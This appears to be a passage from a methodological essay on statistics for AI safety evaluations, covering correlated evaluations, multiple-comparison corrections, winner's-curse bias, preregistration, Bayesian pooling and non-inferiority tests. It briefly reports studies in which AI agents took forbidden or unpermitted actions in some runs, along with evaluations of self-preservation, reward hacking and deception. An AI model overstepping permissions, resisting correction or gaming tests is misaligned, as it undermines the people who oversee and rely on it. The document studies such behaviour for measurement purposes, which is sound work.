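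Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, found a much stronger pattern. They tested 24 models from nine providers in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours. The mean correlation between behaviours was 0.540, more than 95% of the correlations were positive, and the first component captured 60.2% of the variation. They compare this component to the general factor in human intelligence tests.

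Self-preservation was the only behaviour that correlated negatively with the first component (−0.113). Petrova and Burden read this as a possible tension between self-preservation and general alignment. With only 24 models, however, the 95% interval for that correlation is about −0.5 to +0.3, so the data show that self-preservation does not share the strong common pattern, but they do not establish that it is negatively related to it.

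Several differences between the studies could explain the gap between 0.107 and 0.540:

- **Range of models.** Pass rates in the second study ran from 43% to 90%. Mixing very good and very poor models raises correlations, since the poor ones tend to do badly on everything. Thirteen models from one company probably differ less.
- **Format and grader.** Petrova and Burden used one style of scenario and one AI judge for all 37 behaviours, while the OpenAI evaluations came from many teams and used different formats and graders. The judge's scores agreed well with people's (a correlation of 0.84 on 50 scenarios), but it seldom agreed with them about which specific failures had occurred. That would fit a judge that forms a general impression of a model's answer and lets it colour every score.
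- **General ability.** The common factor in the second study had a correlation of 0.72 with an index of general capability, so ability could account for about half of its variance.

The two sets of results also differ in how evenly the correlation is spread across pairs of evaluations. If every pair of *T* evaluations had the same correlation ρ, the first component would explain [1 + (*T* − 1)ρ]/*T* of the variance, which is one divided by the effective number. This formula gives 55% for the second study, close to the observed 60%, so a single common factor describes the data fairly well. It gives only 13% for the OpenAI models, less than half of the observed 28%. The shuffled data show that chance explains part of the excess. The rest suggests that some groups of evaluations are closely related while others have little or nothing in common.

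Larger samples of models support the idea that evaluations fall into separate groups. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety tests on 134 models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. A single factor fitted poorly and explained 47% of the variance. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Two tests of refusing harmful requests correlated at 0.89 with each other, and each correlated at about −0.7 with a test that rewards answering harmless requests. Desai and colleagues found the same opposition between refusal and over-refusal. An average correlation such as 0.107 may therefore combine strong positive and strong negative correlations.

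Small samples of models can suggest patterns that aren't there. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found an apparent trade-off between two tests of AI agents, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. Leaving out each developer's models in turn gave correlations from −0.22 to +0.39, and a quarter of random groups of seven models had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

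Thirteen models are not many more than seven, and successive versions from one company are hardly independent. Shuffling treats these versions as independent, so the evidence that 0.107 is above zero is weaker than the narrow interval suggests.

### What this could do to 44 wins

With 53 independent evaluations and no effect, the expected number of wins is 26.5 and the standard deviation is √(53/4) = 3.64, so 44 wins is 4.8 standard deviations above expectation. If the wins are correlated, the standard deviation grows by the square root of the variance inflation:

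| Assumed correlation between wins | Variance inflation | Effective number of evaluations | *z* for 44 wins | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 53 | 4.8 | 0.0000015 |
| 0.063 | 4.3 | 12 | 2.3 | 0.02 |
| 0.107 | 6.6 | 8 | 1.9 | 0.06 |
| 0.54 | 29 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.37 |

These rows are illustrations and do not correct the OpenAI result. They use correlations between scores across models, but the calculation needs the correlation between errors within one comparison, which could be lower or higher. For a claim about only these two finished models, the error correlation may be close to zero, because most of the evaluations presumably use different test items. For a claim about the method, it depends on how much training runs vary and whether they vary in the same direction on every evaluation.

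Even if 0.107 were the correlation between errors, the correlation between wins would be a little lower, because a win depends only on the sign of an effect. For normally distributed errors, the correlation between signs is (2/π) × arcsin ρ, or 0.068 here, and *z* would be 2.3 instead of 1.9. The 44 wins are not significant at the 0.05 level if the correlation between wins exceeds about 0.096, so the conclusion depends on whether that correlation, which has not been measured, is closer to 0.05 or to 0.15.

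The mean gain is less sensitive to shared error than the number of wins. A small shift common to all evaluations can produce many wins if most true effects are close to zero, but it can't produce a mean gain of 9.1 points. With a common error of 3 points, which is only a rough guide, that gain would still be about three standard errors from zero, however many evaluations there were.

### Remedies and their limits

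The simplest remedy is to group related evaluations into families, average the effects within each family and analyse those averages. If the first seven evaluations in the table form one family and the other three stand alone, the family effects are +2.1, +26.0, −1.2 and −9.0. The method then wins on two of four families instead of eight of ten evaluations, and the p-value of the t-test rises from 0.31 to 0.60. The mean rises from 3.0 to 4.5 because evaluation 8 now has a quarter of the weight instead of a tenth. Grouping removes the extra weight that large families get, but it gives more weight to evaluations that stand alone, including unusual ones.

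The result also depends on how the analyst groups the evaluations, and topic is an unreliable basis for grouping. Jagadeesh and colleagues found strong correlations between some evaluations of the same behaviour, such as two of sycophancy, but not between two of reward hacking. Desai and colleagues found that a test of gender bias ranked models more similarly to its own race version than to other tests of gender bias. To keep the groups as independent as possible, it makes more sense to group evaluations that share items, a grader or a design, and to choose the groups before seeing the effects.

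*Robust variance estimation* keeps the individual effects but allows any pattern of correlation within a family. For a plain mean of *T* effects, it sums each family's deviations from the overall mean, squares each total, and divides the sum of the squares by *T*² to estimate the variance. If the deviations in a family all have the same sign, they don't cancel before squaring, so the standard error is larger. In the table, the standard error rises from 2.80 to 3.13 with the usual adjustment for the number of families. The method doesn't need an estimate of ρ, but it is reliable only with at least a few dozen families, far more than the four in the table.

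A *cluster bootstrap* resamples whole families with replacement and recalculates the mean each time. Desai and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used this method to resample model families or developers instead of families of evaluations. In Wang and colleagues' study, a correlation of 0.72 between two tests of harmful compliance had an interval from 0.17 to 0.97, even though it was based on 19 models. The bootstrap is also unreliable with few families. With the four above, about 32% of the draws would leave out evaluation 8, and the mean would jump depending on whether it was included.

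A less drastic option is to give overlapping evaluations less weight. *Balance of Benchmarks* scores the similarity of each pair of tests from 0 to 1, based on their written descriptions. It then gives each test a weight of one divided by the sum of its similarities to every test in the set, including itself. A test unlike any other has a weight of 1, and four identical entries have a weight of ¼ each. In the paper, adding four copies of a test to a table of 354 models moved the models by an average of 1.9 places in the ranking with equal weights and 0.6 with these weights.

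The evidence that such weights also identify correlated errors is weak. In another large collection of tests, the similarity of two tests' descriptions was almost unrelated to whether their scores departed from expectation together. Predictions of new results using these weights were no better than predictions using equal weights.

Weighting also doesn't distinguish a copy of an evaluation from a new measurement of the same behaviour. In a simulation in *Balance of Benchmarks* that held the total weight of each ability fixed, new independent measurements reduced the error in the estimate but copies did not. A team that discards every overlapping evaluation will therefore lose the information from any independent measurements among them.

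Correlations of scores across models are no better as a basis for the weights. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks Through Perplexity in the Wild* (Wu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared 89 tests on 32 models and found that almost all the performance correlations were high, partly because question format and test family affected them. The paper instead uses snippets of ordinary text, chosen because how well a model predicts them forecasts its score on a test. With billions of candidate words and only 32 models, some of those snippets will fit the scores by chance.

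Leaving out one family at a time is crude but easy to understand. In the table, the mean effect ranges from 0.5 (without evaluation 8) to 5.3 (without the first seven), so it stays positive but depends heavily on one family. This method shows which family affects the mean most, but it does not give a p-value and can miss a problem that two families share.

All of these remedies rely on differences between families, so, like the t-test, they can't detect a lucky training run or a biased grader that shifts every family's results by the same amount.

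### Is shared structure good news?

Correlation among evaluations may also be a reason for optimism. If one underlying tendency, such as honesty, drives many behaviours, then improving it should improve all of them, including behaviours that nobody has tested. Jagadeesh and colleagues make this their central hypothesis, suggesting that alignment may be "relatively low-dimensional", so that training on a set of broad traits can help on many seemingly unrelated evaluations. Petrova and Burden similarly suggest that training on one property may transfer to others.

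This argument infers the correlation of true effects from the correlation of scores, which isn't always valid. Medicine has the same problem with *surrogate* outcomes, such as counts of CD4 immune cells used in place of the development of AIDS. Patients with higher counts stay healthier, but a drug that raises the count may not keep them healthy. Researchers need to know whether the drugs that raise the count most also prevent the most illness. *Dealing with partial missing correlations in multivariate and surrogate meta-analyses* (2026) describes a model in which the between-study correlation links the surrogate to the outcome of interest.

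Safety scores could correlate across models for reasons other than transfer from one behaviour to another. Petrova and Burden acknowledge one such reason, that developers may work on many behaviours at once. Models from a company with a large safety team would then score well on both honesty and jailbreak resistance, even if training on honesty had no effect on jailbreaks.

The common tendency also appears weak in the OpenAI data. Jagadeesh and colleagues calculated the first component from all but one evaluation and used it to predict how the models would rank on the one left out. The mean correlation between prediction and result was 0.288, or 0.165 after removing general ability. A correlation of 0.288 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in ranks.

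The training experiments are much better evidence of transfer than the correlations across models. A survey of finished models could not have shown that training only on health conversations improves behaviour in other domains. Correlation across models also did not always predict where gains appeared. Scores on the trait evaluation correlated at 0.76 with scores on OpenAI's test of compliance with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Yet on items that neither model refused, what seems to be the same test improved by only 1.6 points, while the impossible coding problems improved by 21.8. This one case is weak evidence, because the compliance score started at 79% and had less room to rise.

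If the optimistic view is right and a single tendency drives most of the evaluations, training that strengthens it will bring benefits across most of them. But a training run that happens to strengthen the tendency by chance will also raise most of the scores together. On this view, the 44 wins across 53 evaluations are mainly one finding, that a common tendency improved in this model.

A larger experiment could separate the correlation of true effects, which reflects transfer, from the correlation of errors, which reflects luck. It would train several models with each of many methods and test them all on the same evaluations. Differences between methods would show whether gains on one behaviour usually come with gains on another, and differences between runs of the same method would show how much chance makes results on different evaluations vary together. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's AI agents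 tried 1,601 methods, many of them on several evaluations of the same failure, which is close to what the comparison between methods requires.

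## Correcting for many comparisons

Even if the 44 wins are little more than one finding, a team will want to know which behaviours improved and which got worse. That requires testing each evaluation separately, and some of those tests will be significant by chance. If an intervention has no effect, 53 independent tests at the 5% level will produce on average 53 × 0.05 = 2.65 false positives, split evenly between apparent gains and apparent regressions. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵³, or 93%, compared with 40% for ten tests.

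Correlation between the results does not change the average of 2.65 false positives, but it makes them cluster, so many useless interventions would have none and a few would have a large number.

A correction for multiple comparisons makes the cut-off stricter to limit one of two error rates. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive across all the tests. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

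### Four correction procedures

Suppose there are *T* tests and the chosen error rate is 5%.

- *Bonferroni* divides the cut-off by the number of tests, so a p-value must be at most 0.05/*T*. This limits the family-wise error rate under any kind of dependence, because the probability that at least one of several errors occurs can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities.
- *Holm* (1979) compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/*T*, the next smallest with 0.05/(*T* − 1), the next with 0.05/(*T* − 2) and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold, and all the earlier ones are significant. It has the same guarantee as Bonferroni, also under any dependence, and never finds fewer results.
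- *Benjamini-Hochberg* (1995) limits the false discovery rate. It sorts the p-values in the same way and finds the largest rank *i* at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × *i*/*T*. That result and all those with smaller p-values are significant. The guarantee covers independent tests and some forms of positive correlation.
- *Benjamini-Yekutieli* (2001) also limits the false discovery rate, but under any dependence. It divides every Benjamini-Hochberg threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*T*, which is 2.9 for ten tests and 4.6 for 53.

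In the ten-evaluation table, four results pass the uncorrected 0.05 cut-off. Here they are with their thresholds:

| Evaluation | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (gain) | below 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 10 (loss) | 0.0027 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 (gain) | 0.046 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
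| 7 (gain) | 0.046 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |

All four procedures leave the same two results, the gain on evaluation 8 and the loss on evaluation 10.

Correction methods don't always agree. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) discusses a trial that gave premature and underweight infants home visits and high-quality child care at eight sites. The effect on test scores was significant at seven sites without correction, five with Bonferroni and six with Benjamini-Hochberg. The paper says Bonferroni implicitly assumes independent tests, but it still works when tests are correlated and is only stricter than necessary. Holm's method usually has a small advantage over a single fixed threshold. When García and Herrera compared five algorithms in pairs, they found five differences with Holm's method and four with a fixed threshold.

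Every correction makes real effects harder to detect. In the earlier example, where the true effect is +2 points and the standard error is 1.5, an uncorrected test detects the effect 27% of the time. Bonferroni lowers this to 7% with ten evaluations and to about 2% with 53. Dror and colleagues therefore suggest controlling the false discovery rate when the number of tests is large and a small share of errors is tolerable. That suits a team choosing which behaviours to investigate further. A family-wise procedure is safer if the team plans to use a pass on one deception evaluation to claim that its method reduces deception.

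Correcting for many comparisons does not fix p-values that were too small to begin with. If the claim is about the method and training runs vary by the 3 points assumed earlier, the p-value for evaluation 10 rises from 0.0027 to 0.034, and only evaluation 8 remains significant under either Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg.

### What the 30 corrected gains mean

Jagadeesh and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure in the OpenAI study and found 30 significant gains and 3 significant regressions. At a false discovery rate of 5%, we would expect at most about 1.7 of those 33 results to be false positives.

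The Benjamini-Hochberg correction was mild here: with 33 of 53 results passing, the cut-off was 0.05 × 33/53, or 0.031, whereas the Bonferroni cut-off would have been 0.0009. Benjamini-Hochberg becomes more lenient as the number of small p-values grows, because each false positive is then a smaller share of the results that pass.

The 5% also applies to the list as a whole, not to each part of it. A false positive is as likely to be a regression as a gain, so if there were 1.7 false positives, about 0.8 would be among the 30 gains (under 3% of them) and about 0.8 among the 3 regressions (more than a quarter of them).

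For some evaluations, the study gives a *q-value*, the lowest false discovery rate at which the result would still be significant. In the health-only experiment, the gain on impossible coding problems has a q-value of 0.0027, and the gain on alignment questions has a q-value of 0.0086. A q-value is not the probability that a gain is false, and it depends on which other evaluations are in the set.

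The 30 gains are results on individual evaluations and don't establish whether the method works overall. Training may also have had an effect on the remaining 20. The trained model won 44 times in total, so 14 of those 20 must have favoured it. A sign test on the 20 gives a p-value of 0.12, which is weak evidence of improvement, but a procedure that tests one evaluation at a time ignores this pattern. The first seven effects in the ten-evaluation table are a clearer example. None of them is significant after correction, yet their average is 3.7 standard errors above zero if their errors are independent. Judging the whole set requires an overall test, such as a test of the mean effect, which needs no correction if it is the only test.

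### Counting improvements without naming them

The earlier claim that at least three of the ten evaluations improved came from the *partial conjunction test*, which Benjamini and Heller introduced in 2008 and Dror and colleagues applied to language technology. To support a claim that at least *u* evaluations improved, the test must reject the null hypothesis that fewer than *u* did.

To test whether at least *u* evaluations improved, the analyst calculates a one-sided p-value for improvement on each evaluation and sets aside the *u* − 1 smallest. If fewer than *u* evaluations truly improved, real improvements can account for at most *u* − 1 small p-values, so the remaining p-values should be consistent with chance. If they are too small for that to be plausible, the analyst concludes that at least *u* evaluations improved.

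There are two common ways to test the remaining p-values, where *p*₍ᵤ₎ is the smallest of them:

- The Bonferroni version multiplies *p*₍ᵤ₎ by the number that remain, *T* − *u* + 1. It is valid under any dependence.
- The Fisher version applies Fisher's method to those that remain, so it requires independence.

The analyst raises *u* one step at a time and stops when the p-value exceeds 0.05. In the ten-evaluation table, the sorted one-sided p-values, with evaluation numbers in parentheses, are <0.0001 (8), 0.023 (3), 0.023 (7), 0.067 (4), 0.091 (1), 0.106 (6), 0.159 (2), 0.309 (5), 0.933 (9) and 0.999 (10).

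| Claim | Fisher sum (degrees of freedom) | Fisher p-value | Bonferroni p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one improved | 83.9 (20) | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| At least two improved | 36.0 (18) | 0.007 | 0.20 |
| At least three improved | 28.4 (16) | 0.028 | 0.18 |
| At least four improved | 20.9 (14) | 0.10 | 0.47 |

The choice between "at least three" and the more cautious "at least one" therefore depends on whether the evaluations are independent. Dror and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with no real differences, two thirds of which were in groups with correlations of 0.2 or 0.5. The Fisher version produced a false improvement in 23% of the simulations, and the Bonferroni version did so in 4.6%. If the first seven evaluations in the table share items or a grader, "at least one" is the safer claim.

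The Fisher count can be higher than the number of individually significant results. In one comparison of two programs that analyse grammar, the difference was significant for only two of seven types of text, but the Fisher count supported an improvement on at least five, without showing which five. Similarly, "at least three improved" in the table does not establish that evaluations 3, 7 and 8 are the three. To identify which evaluations improved, Dror and colleagues recommend Holm's procedure, which always finds as many as the Bonferroni version counts.

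The test can also count losses. The Bonferroni version detects at least one loss in the table (p = 0.013), although Fisher's method, as before, does not. To have 95% confidence that a claim about gains and a claim about losses are both correct, the analyst can allow each an error rate of 2.5%. If the evaluations are independent, the analyst can then conclude that at least two improved and at least one got worse.

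The p-values must be one-sided, and Dror and colleagues seem to have overlooked this. In one of their examples, they compare two programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on in 23 languages. They conclude that the first program is better in at least 16 languages, although it scored higher in only 13. Of the six languages they name as improvements, the first program scored lower in three (Tamil, Basque and Indonesian). The p-values were apparently two-sided, so a large loss counted as evidence of improvement. In the ten-evaluation table, the same mistake would raise the count from three to four because of the loss on evaluation 10.

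### The best of 150 methods

A team makes many comparisons when it tests one method on many evaluations, but also when it tries many methods and reports the best. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their AI agents' reported result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods and is therefore "biased upwards".

If all 150 methods were useless and each score had a standard error of 3 points, the top-scoring method would still appear to gain about 8 points, with a p-value of about 0.008. This is because the highest of 150 independent errors is on average about 2.6 standard errors above zero.

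The bias is smaller when the methods differ in their true effects. If those effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, the observed scores have a standard deviation of √(5² + 3²) = 5.8. The winner will then score about 15 points above the average method, with about 11 points from its true effect and 4 from luck. The agents also built on each other's work, which left many early methods with little chance of winning and probably reduces the bias further.

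Selection also makes it harder to compare the agents with people. The human researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven failures, or about four per failure. The best score among four equally good methods is on average only one standard error too high. With a standard error of 3 points, selection alone would put the agents about 5 points ahead. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison, mainly because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

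Correcting the p-value for 150 tests would usually prevent a winning method with no real effect from being statistically significant, but it wouldn't change the estimated gain of 8 points. A better estimate requires data that wasn't used to select the method. Errors on a new evaluation didn't help the method win, so they are as likely to lower its score as to raise it.

A held-out evaluation loses this advantage once the team uses it to choose a method. Chen and colleagues chose the leading method with the highest score on the held-out evaluation. If they had chosen among five equally good methods, the winner's held-out score would be about 1.2 standard errors too high. They therefore call that evaluation a validation set and treat the AI auditor's grades as the test, because they didn't use those grades to select anything. Their claim that the methods generalise to the held-out evaluation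 avoids the problem because it uses the method with the highest score on the original evaluations.

A held-out evaluation can't correct for luck in the training run, because a model that happened to turn out unusually safe will probably do well on that evaluation too. Chen and colleagues applied the selected methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, which required new training runs, and the gains on the held-out evaluations persisted.

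### Plans fixed in advance

Researchers can make many comparisons without noticing. Gelman and colleagues describe a survey analysis that found that 52% of the children of "very attractive" people were girls, against 44% for everyone else, with a p-value of 0.015. They counted 20 comparisons that would have been equally natural, using other cut-offs on the attractiveness scale or other waves of the survey. A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests would require a p-value of 0.0025 or lower. A safety team has similar freedom when it chooses a training checkpoint, a grader or a way to average the scores.

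The usual remedy is to write an analysis plan before seeing the results. The plan lists one or a few *primary* tests, which decide the main conclusion, and labels the others *secondary*. Any analysis the team thinks of later is *post hoc* and can only suggest ideas for further testing.

Zhao and Lin (2026), in *DEPUTYBENCH*, followed such a plan in testing whether AI agents that work for a company act only with permission. In a controlled study, six models carried out 28 office tasks in several versions. Sometimes the company's records allowed the requested action, sometimes they forbade it, and sometimes the deciding record was missing. The primary analyses asked three questions:

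- Did each model complete permitted actions more often than it carried out forbidden ones? All six did, with a p-value of 0.0006 each after a Holm correction across the six models.
- Did each model act less often when the record was missing than when it gave permission? Again all six did, with the same corrected p-values.
- Did average success stay within five points when only irrelevant details changed? It fell by 1.0 point, with a 90% interval from −3.3 to +1.3, which is inside the margin.

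Zhao and Lin applied the Holm correction separately to two sets of six tests, so the probability of at least one false positive among the twelve could be as high as 10%. This makes no difference here, because all twelve results would remain significant under a joint correction.

Zhao and Lin's most interesting finding came from a secondary analysis. The models took the restricted action in 10.3% of runs when the record was missing and in 3.5% when it forbade the action, a difference of 6.8 points (interval 1.9 to 13.0). In a post hoc breakdown, four privacy tasks produced 61 of the 100 cases with missing records, and without those tasks the difference is 1.8 points (−0.7 to +4.3). Zhao and Lin chose the four tasks because they had the most cases, so excluding them was bound to shrink the difference. They label both analyses clearly, so readers can see that neither has the protection of the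 primary tests.

A plan can be simple and imperfect. Zhao and Lin froze the tasks 17 minutes before the first run. They registered a change to the scoring rules during the runs, before inspecting the results. They wrote the analysis script after seeing how many results fell into each scoring category, but before calculating any rates. This is weaker than a complete plan, but they recorded the times and changes, so readers can judge for themselves. Chen and colleagues froze a description of each method before scoring it, so that neither agents nor people could adjust the rationale to fit the result.

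The primary test of a safety training method could be its mean effect over a fixed list of evaluations. Tests of its effect on individual evaluations would then be secondary and corrected for multiple comparisons.

### Whether Bayesians need to correct

Gelman and colleagues argue that partial pooling usually makes these corrections unnecessary. Like Benavoli and colleagues, they hold that an effect is almost never exactly zero. They therefore worry about getting the sign of an effect wrong or greatly exaggerating its size, rather than about false positives in the usual sense. Bonferroni widens the interval around an exaggerated estimate without changing the estimate, whereas partial pooling shifts the estimate toward the others.

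For two evaluations with the same standard error, pooling multiplies the *z* of the difference between them by

1 / √(1 + SE²/τ²),

which is always less than one. In a simulation of eight schools with small differences between them, at least one pair of schools differed significantly in 47% of runs without pooling and in 5% with it. Without pooling, only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. With pooling, 89% did.

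In *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem*, Gelman (2016) simulated a million effects with a standard deviation half as large as the standard error. The ordinary 95% interval excluded zero for 7.4% of them. Those estimates averaged 2.45 in absolute value, while the true effects averaged 0.56, and 14% of the estimates had the wrong sign. Only 62 of the million Bayesian intervals excluded zero, and those estimates averaged 0.95 against a true average of 0.97. The Bayesian approach works here because the prior matches the distribution that generated the effects. Gelman points out that flat priors don't have this benefit.

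Shrinkage can also largely remove the bias from selecting the most significant effect. *Multivariate Bayesian Logistic Regression for Analysis of Clinical Study Safety Issues* (2012) reports 2,000 simulations of drug-safety data. In each one, the researchers picked the most significant of 80 or 160 estimated effects. The true values of the chosen effects averaged 0.976, and the shrunken estimates were off by 0.004 on average.

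On the ten-evaluation table, the outcome depends on what the model pools towards. Here a result counts as significant if its 95% interval excludes zero:

| Approach | Significant gains | Significant losses |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3, 7, 8 | 10 |
| Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg | 8 | 10 |
| Pooling towards zero, τ = 3.2 | 8 | 10 |
| Pooling towards the estimated mean, τ = 3.2 | 3, 7, 8 | None |
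| Pooling towards the estimated mean, τ = 7.3 | 3, 7, 8 | 10 |

Pooling towards zero gives the same results as Holm's method. The usual hierarchical model instead pools towards the estimated mean, which is positive here. The two borderline gains then remain significant because the other evaluations support them, and with the smaller τ the loss on evaluation 10 is no longer significant. This is a problem when the question is whether each effect differs from zero. It doesn't arise when Gelman and colleagues compare sites or schools with each other, because the mean cancels out.

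Ogle, Peltier and colleagues (2019), in *Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?*, tested the argument in 2,016 simulated settings. They gave some groups identical true means and counted an error whenever the model found a difference between them. The family-wise error rate exceeded 5% in about 73% of the settings, though it was never higher than without pooling. Keeping the rate at 5% required pooling of roughly 0.5 to 0.65 on their scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A similar calculation for the ten-evaluation table, with τ at 3.2, gives only about 0.23.

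The 73% figure depends on which settings Ogle and colleagues chose, and Gelman would object that no two groups have exactly the same mean. That objection is convincing for two separately trained models, but less so for a method's average effect over many training runs, which could be very close to zero.

*Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) favours shrinkage but notes that it requires all the outcomes to share a scale and doesn't let researchers fix the false positive rate exactly in advance. Gelman and colleagues accept that outcomes from very different domains need a more careful model, and most sets of safety evaluations cover very different domains. They also concede that Bonferroni may be reasonable in the survey about attractive parents, because real differences in sex ratios are tiny.

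If an effect of exactly zero is plausible, the correction has to come from the prior. Suppose an analyst gives each of 53 evaluations an independent 50% chance of a real effect. The prior probability that the intervention has no effect on any of them is then 1 in 2⁵³, or about one in nine quadrillion. However many evaluations show no effect, the prior for the next one stays at 50%. *BayesVarSel* (2016), a guide to software for choosing variables in a statistical model, recommends a prior by Scott and Berger that treats the share of real effects as unknown, with every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. The prior probability of no effect anywhere is then 1 in 54, and each null result lowers the probability of an effect on the other evaluations. *Bayesian Multiplicity Correction in the Probabilistic Forward Stepwise Framework* (2026) finds even this type of prior too weak when there are very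 many candidate variables.

So Bayesians also need to allow for the number of comparisons, but they can do it in the prior instead of adjusting p-values afterwards. Sjölander and Vansteelandt argue in *Frequentist versus Bayesian approaches to multiple testing* (2019) that this is better, because frequentist theory can't distinguish relevant corrections from irrelevant ones. This is a real difficulty, because evaluation 10's p-value of 0.0027 would no longer pass Holm's correction if the evaluation belonged to a set of 53 and the other 43 showed nothing unusual.

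Greenland and Hofman (2019) reply in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism* that the purpose of the analysis determines which tests to correct together, and that frequentists and Bayesians both need to know that purpose. They add that Bonferroni makes sense only when real effects are rare and a false positive does far more harm than a missed effect. A false positive may well be the more harmful error when testing for a safety gain, but when testing for a regression, it is usually worse to miss a real one.

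## Regressions and rival explanations behind a positive overall result

Regressions are easy to miss with the usual significance tests, and correcting for many comparisons makes them easier to miss. Suppose training lowers a score by 5 points and the standard error is 2 points. An uncorrected test at the 0.05 level detects the loss 71% of the time. A Bonferroni correction lowers this to 38% for ten evaluations and 21% for 53.

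Failing to find a significant regression is therefore weak evidence that there is none, but researchers often treat it as proof. *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, a paper on medical statistics, cites a review of 88 studies that investigated or claimed equivalence, 59 of which claimed it because a test for a difference was not significant. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed language model performs as well as the original, and found none whose developers had said in advance how large a difference they would accept.

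### Non-inferiority tests

A *non-inferiority test* puts the burden of proof on the new method. Its null hypothesis is that the true loss is at least as large as a *margin*, the largest loss the team would accept. The team needs some margin because only an infinite sample could show that two treatments are exactly equal, as *Through the looking glass*, a guide to these tests, points out. At the 0.05 level, the trained model passes if

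effect − 1.645 × SE > −margin.

The left side is the lower end of a 90% confidence interval. The multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because only a loss counts against the model. The ten-evaluation table gives these results:

| Evaluation | Effect (standard error) | Lower end of 90% interval | Passes with a margin of 3? | With a margin of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.0 (1.5) | −0.5 | Yes | Yes |
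| 2 | +1.0 (1.0) | −0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | +3.0 (1.5) | +0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | +1.5 (1.0) | −0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | +0.5 (1.0) | −1.1 | Yes | No |
| 6 | +2.5 (2.0) | −0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | +4.0 (2.0) | +0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | +26.0 (4.0) | +19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | −1.2 (0.8) | −2.5 | Yes | No |
| 10 | −9.0 (3.0) | −13.9 | No | No |

The loss on evaluation 9 was not significant, but it could be as large as 2.5 points, so the model passes with a margin of 3 points and would fail with a margin of 2. Evaluation 5 fails the one-point test even though its score rose, because the result is too noisy to rule out a one-point loss. On evaluation 10, the upper end of the interval is −4.1, so the loss very probably exceeds three points. Partial pooling would shrink this estimated loss, which is a reason to run the test on unpooled results when the behaviour is dangerous.

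A team that requires a pass on every evaluation needs no correction for multiple tests. If the true loss on some evaluation reaches the margin, the model can pass overall only by wrongly passing that evaluation, which happens at most 5% of the time. But harmless methods will often fail this requirement. Suppose training changes nothing, each of ten independent evaluations has a standard error of 1.5, and the margin is 3. The model passes any one evaluation 64% of the time and all ten about 1% of the time. Raising the chance of passing all ten to 80% would take about 3.3 times as many items in each evaluation.

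The passes in the table also apply only to these two finished models. If variation between training runs adds a standard deviation of 3 points, as assumed earlier, only evaluations 3, 7 and 8 pass with the three-point margin.

Choosing the margin is a judgement about harm, but medicine has a convention that limits its size. *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy* describes US Food and Drug Administration guidance in which researchers estimate how much better the existing drug is than a placebo, take the lower end of the 95% interval to be cautious, and usually require the new drug to keep at least half of that benefit. A safety team could do the same. If earlier safety training raised the refusal of weapons requests by 20 points, with a 95% interval from 14 to 26, the margin for a new method would be at most 7 points. The team should also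 keep comparing new models with the same reference model. If it compares each model only with the previous one, four models in a row could each lose 6 points and pass, for a total loss of 24 points.

Singh calculates how many items such a test needs. If two models' pass-or-fail results differ on a share *f* of the items and there is no true difference in accuracy, the number is

*n* = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √*f* / margin)².

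With a margin of 2 points, testing a compressed model typically requires about 800 items on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and about 2,160 on MMLU, which tests academic knowledge. Singh says these numbers give 80% power for a two-sided equivalence test, which must rule out both a gain and a loss larger than the margin. However, the formula gives 80% power for the one-sided test above and only about 60% for the two-sided one. Safety training probably changes more answers than compression does, which would increase the number of items needed.

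Failing the test is weak evidence of harm when there are too few items. *Stateful CARS* (2026), a study of tool-using AI agents, tested six variants on the same 15 tasks with a margin of 0.10 on the reward scale. Four variants failed only because their intervals were wider than the margin. Two variants of one configuration differed from the comparison by −0.133 and +0.133, so 15 tasks were too few to show either harm or its absence.

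### The capability check in Anthropic's study

When Chen and colleagues had AI agents invent safety-training methods, they rejected any method that significantly damaged general ability, regardless of its score under the geometric-mean rule. They measured ability with 300 MMLU questions, 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 200 IFEval prompts. A method failed if its 95% interval on any of the three was entirely below the untrained model's.

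Chen and colleagues reported one method for each of ten failures. MMLU scores were flat or higher for eight of the ten methods, and GSM8K scores for seven, but IFEval scores fell for all ten. The IFEval drops were between 9.5 and 12 points for the methods targeting prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination, and all five still passed the check for lost ability. They explain that this check catches only drops above roughly 11 to 13 points, so passing it rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged.

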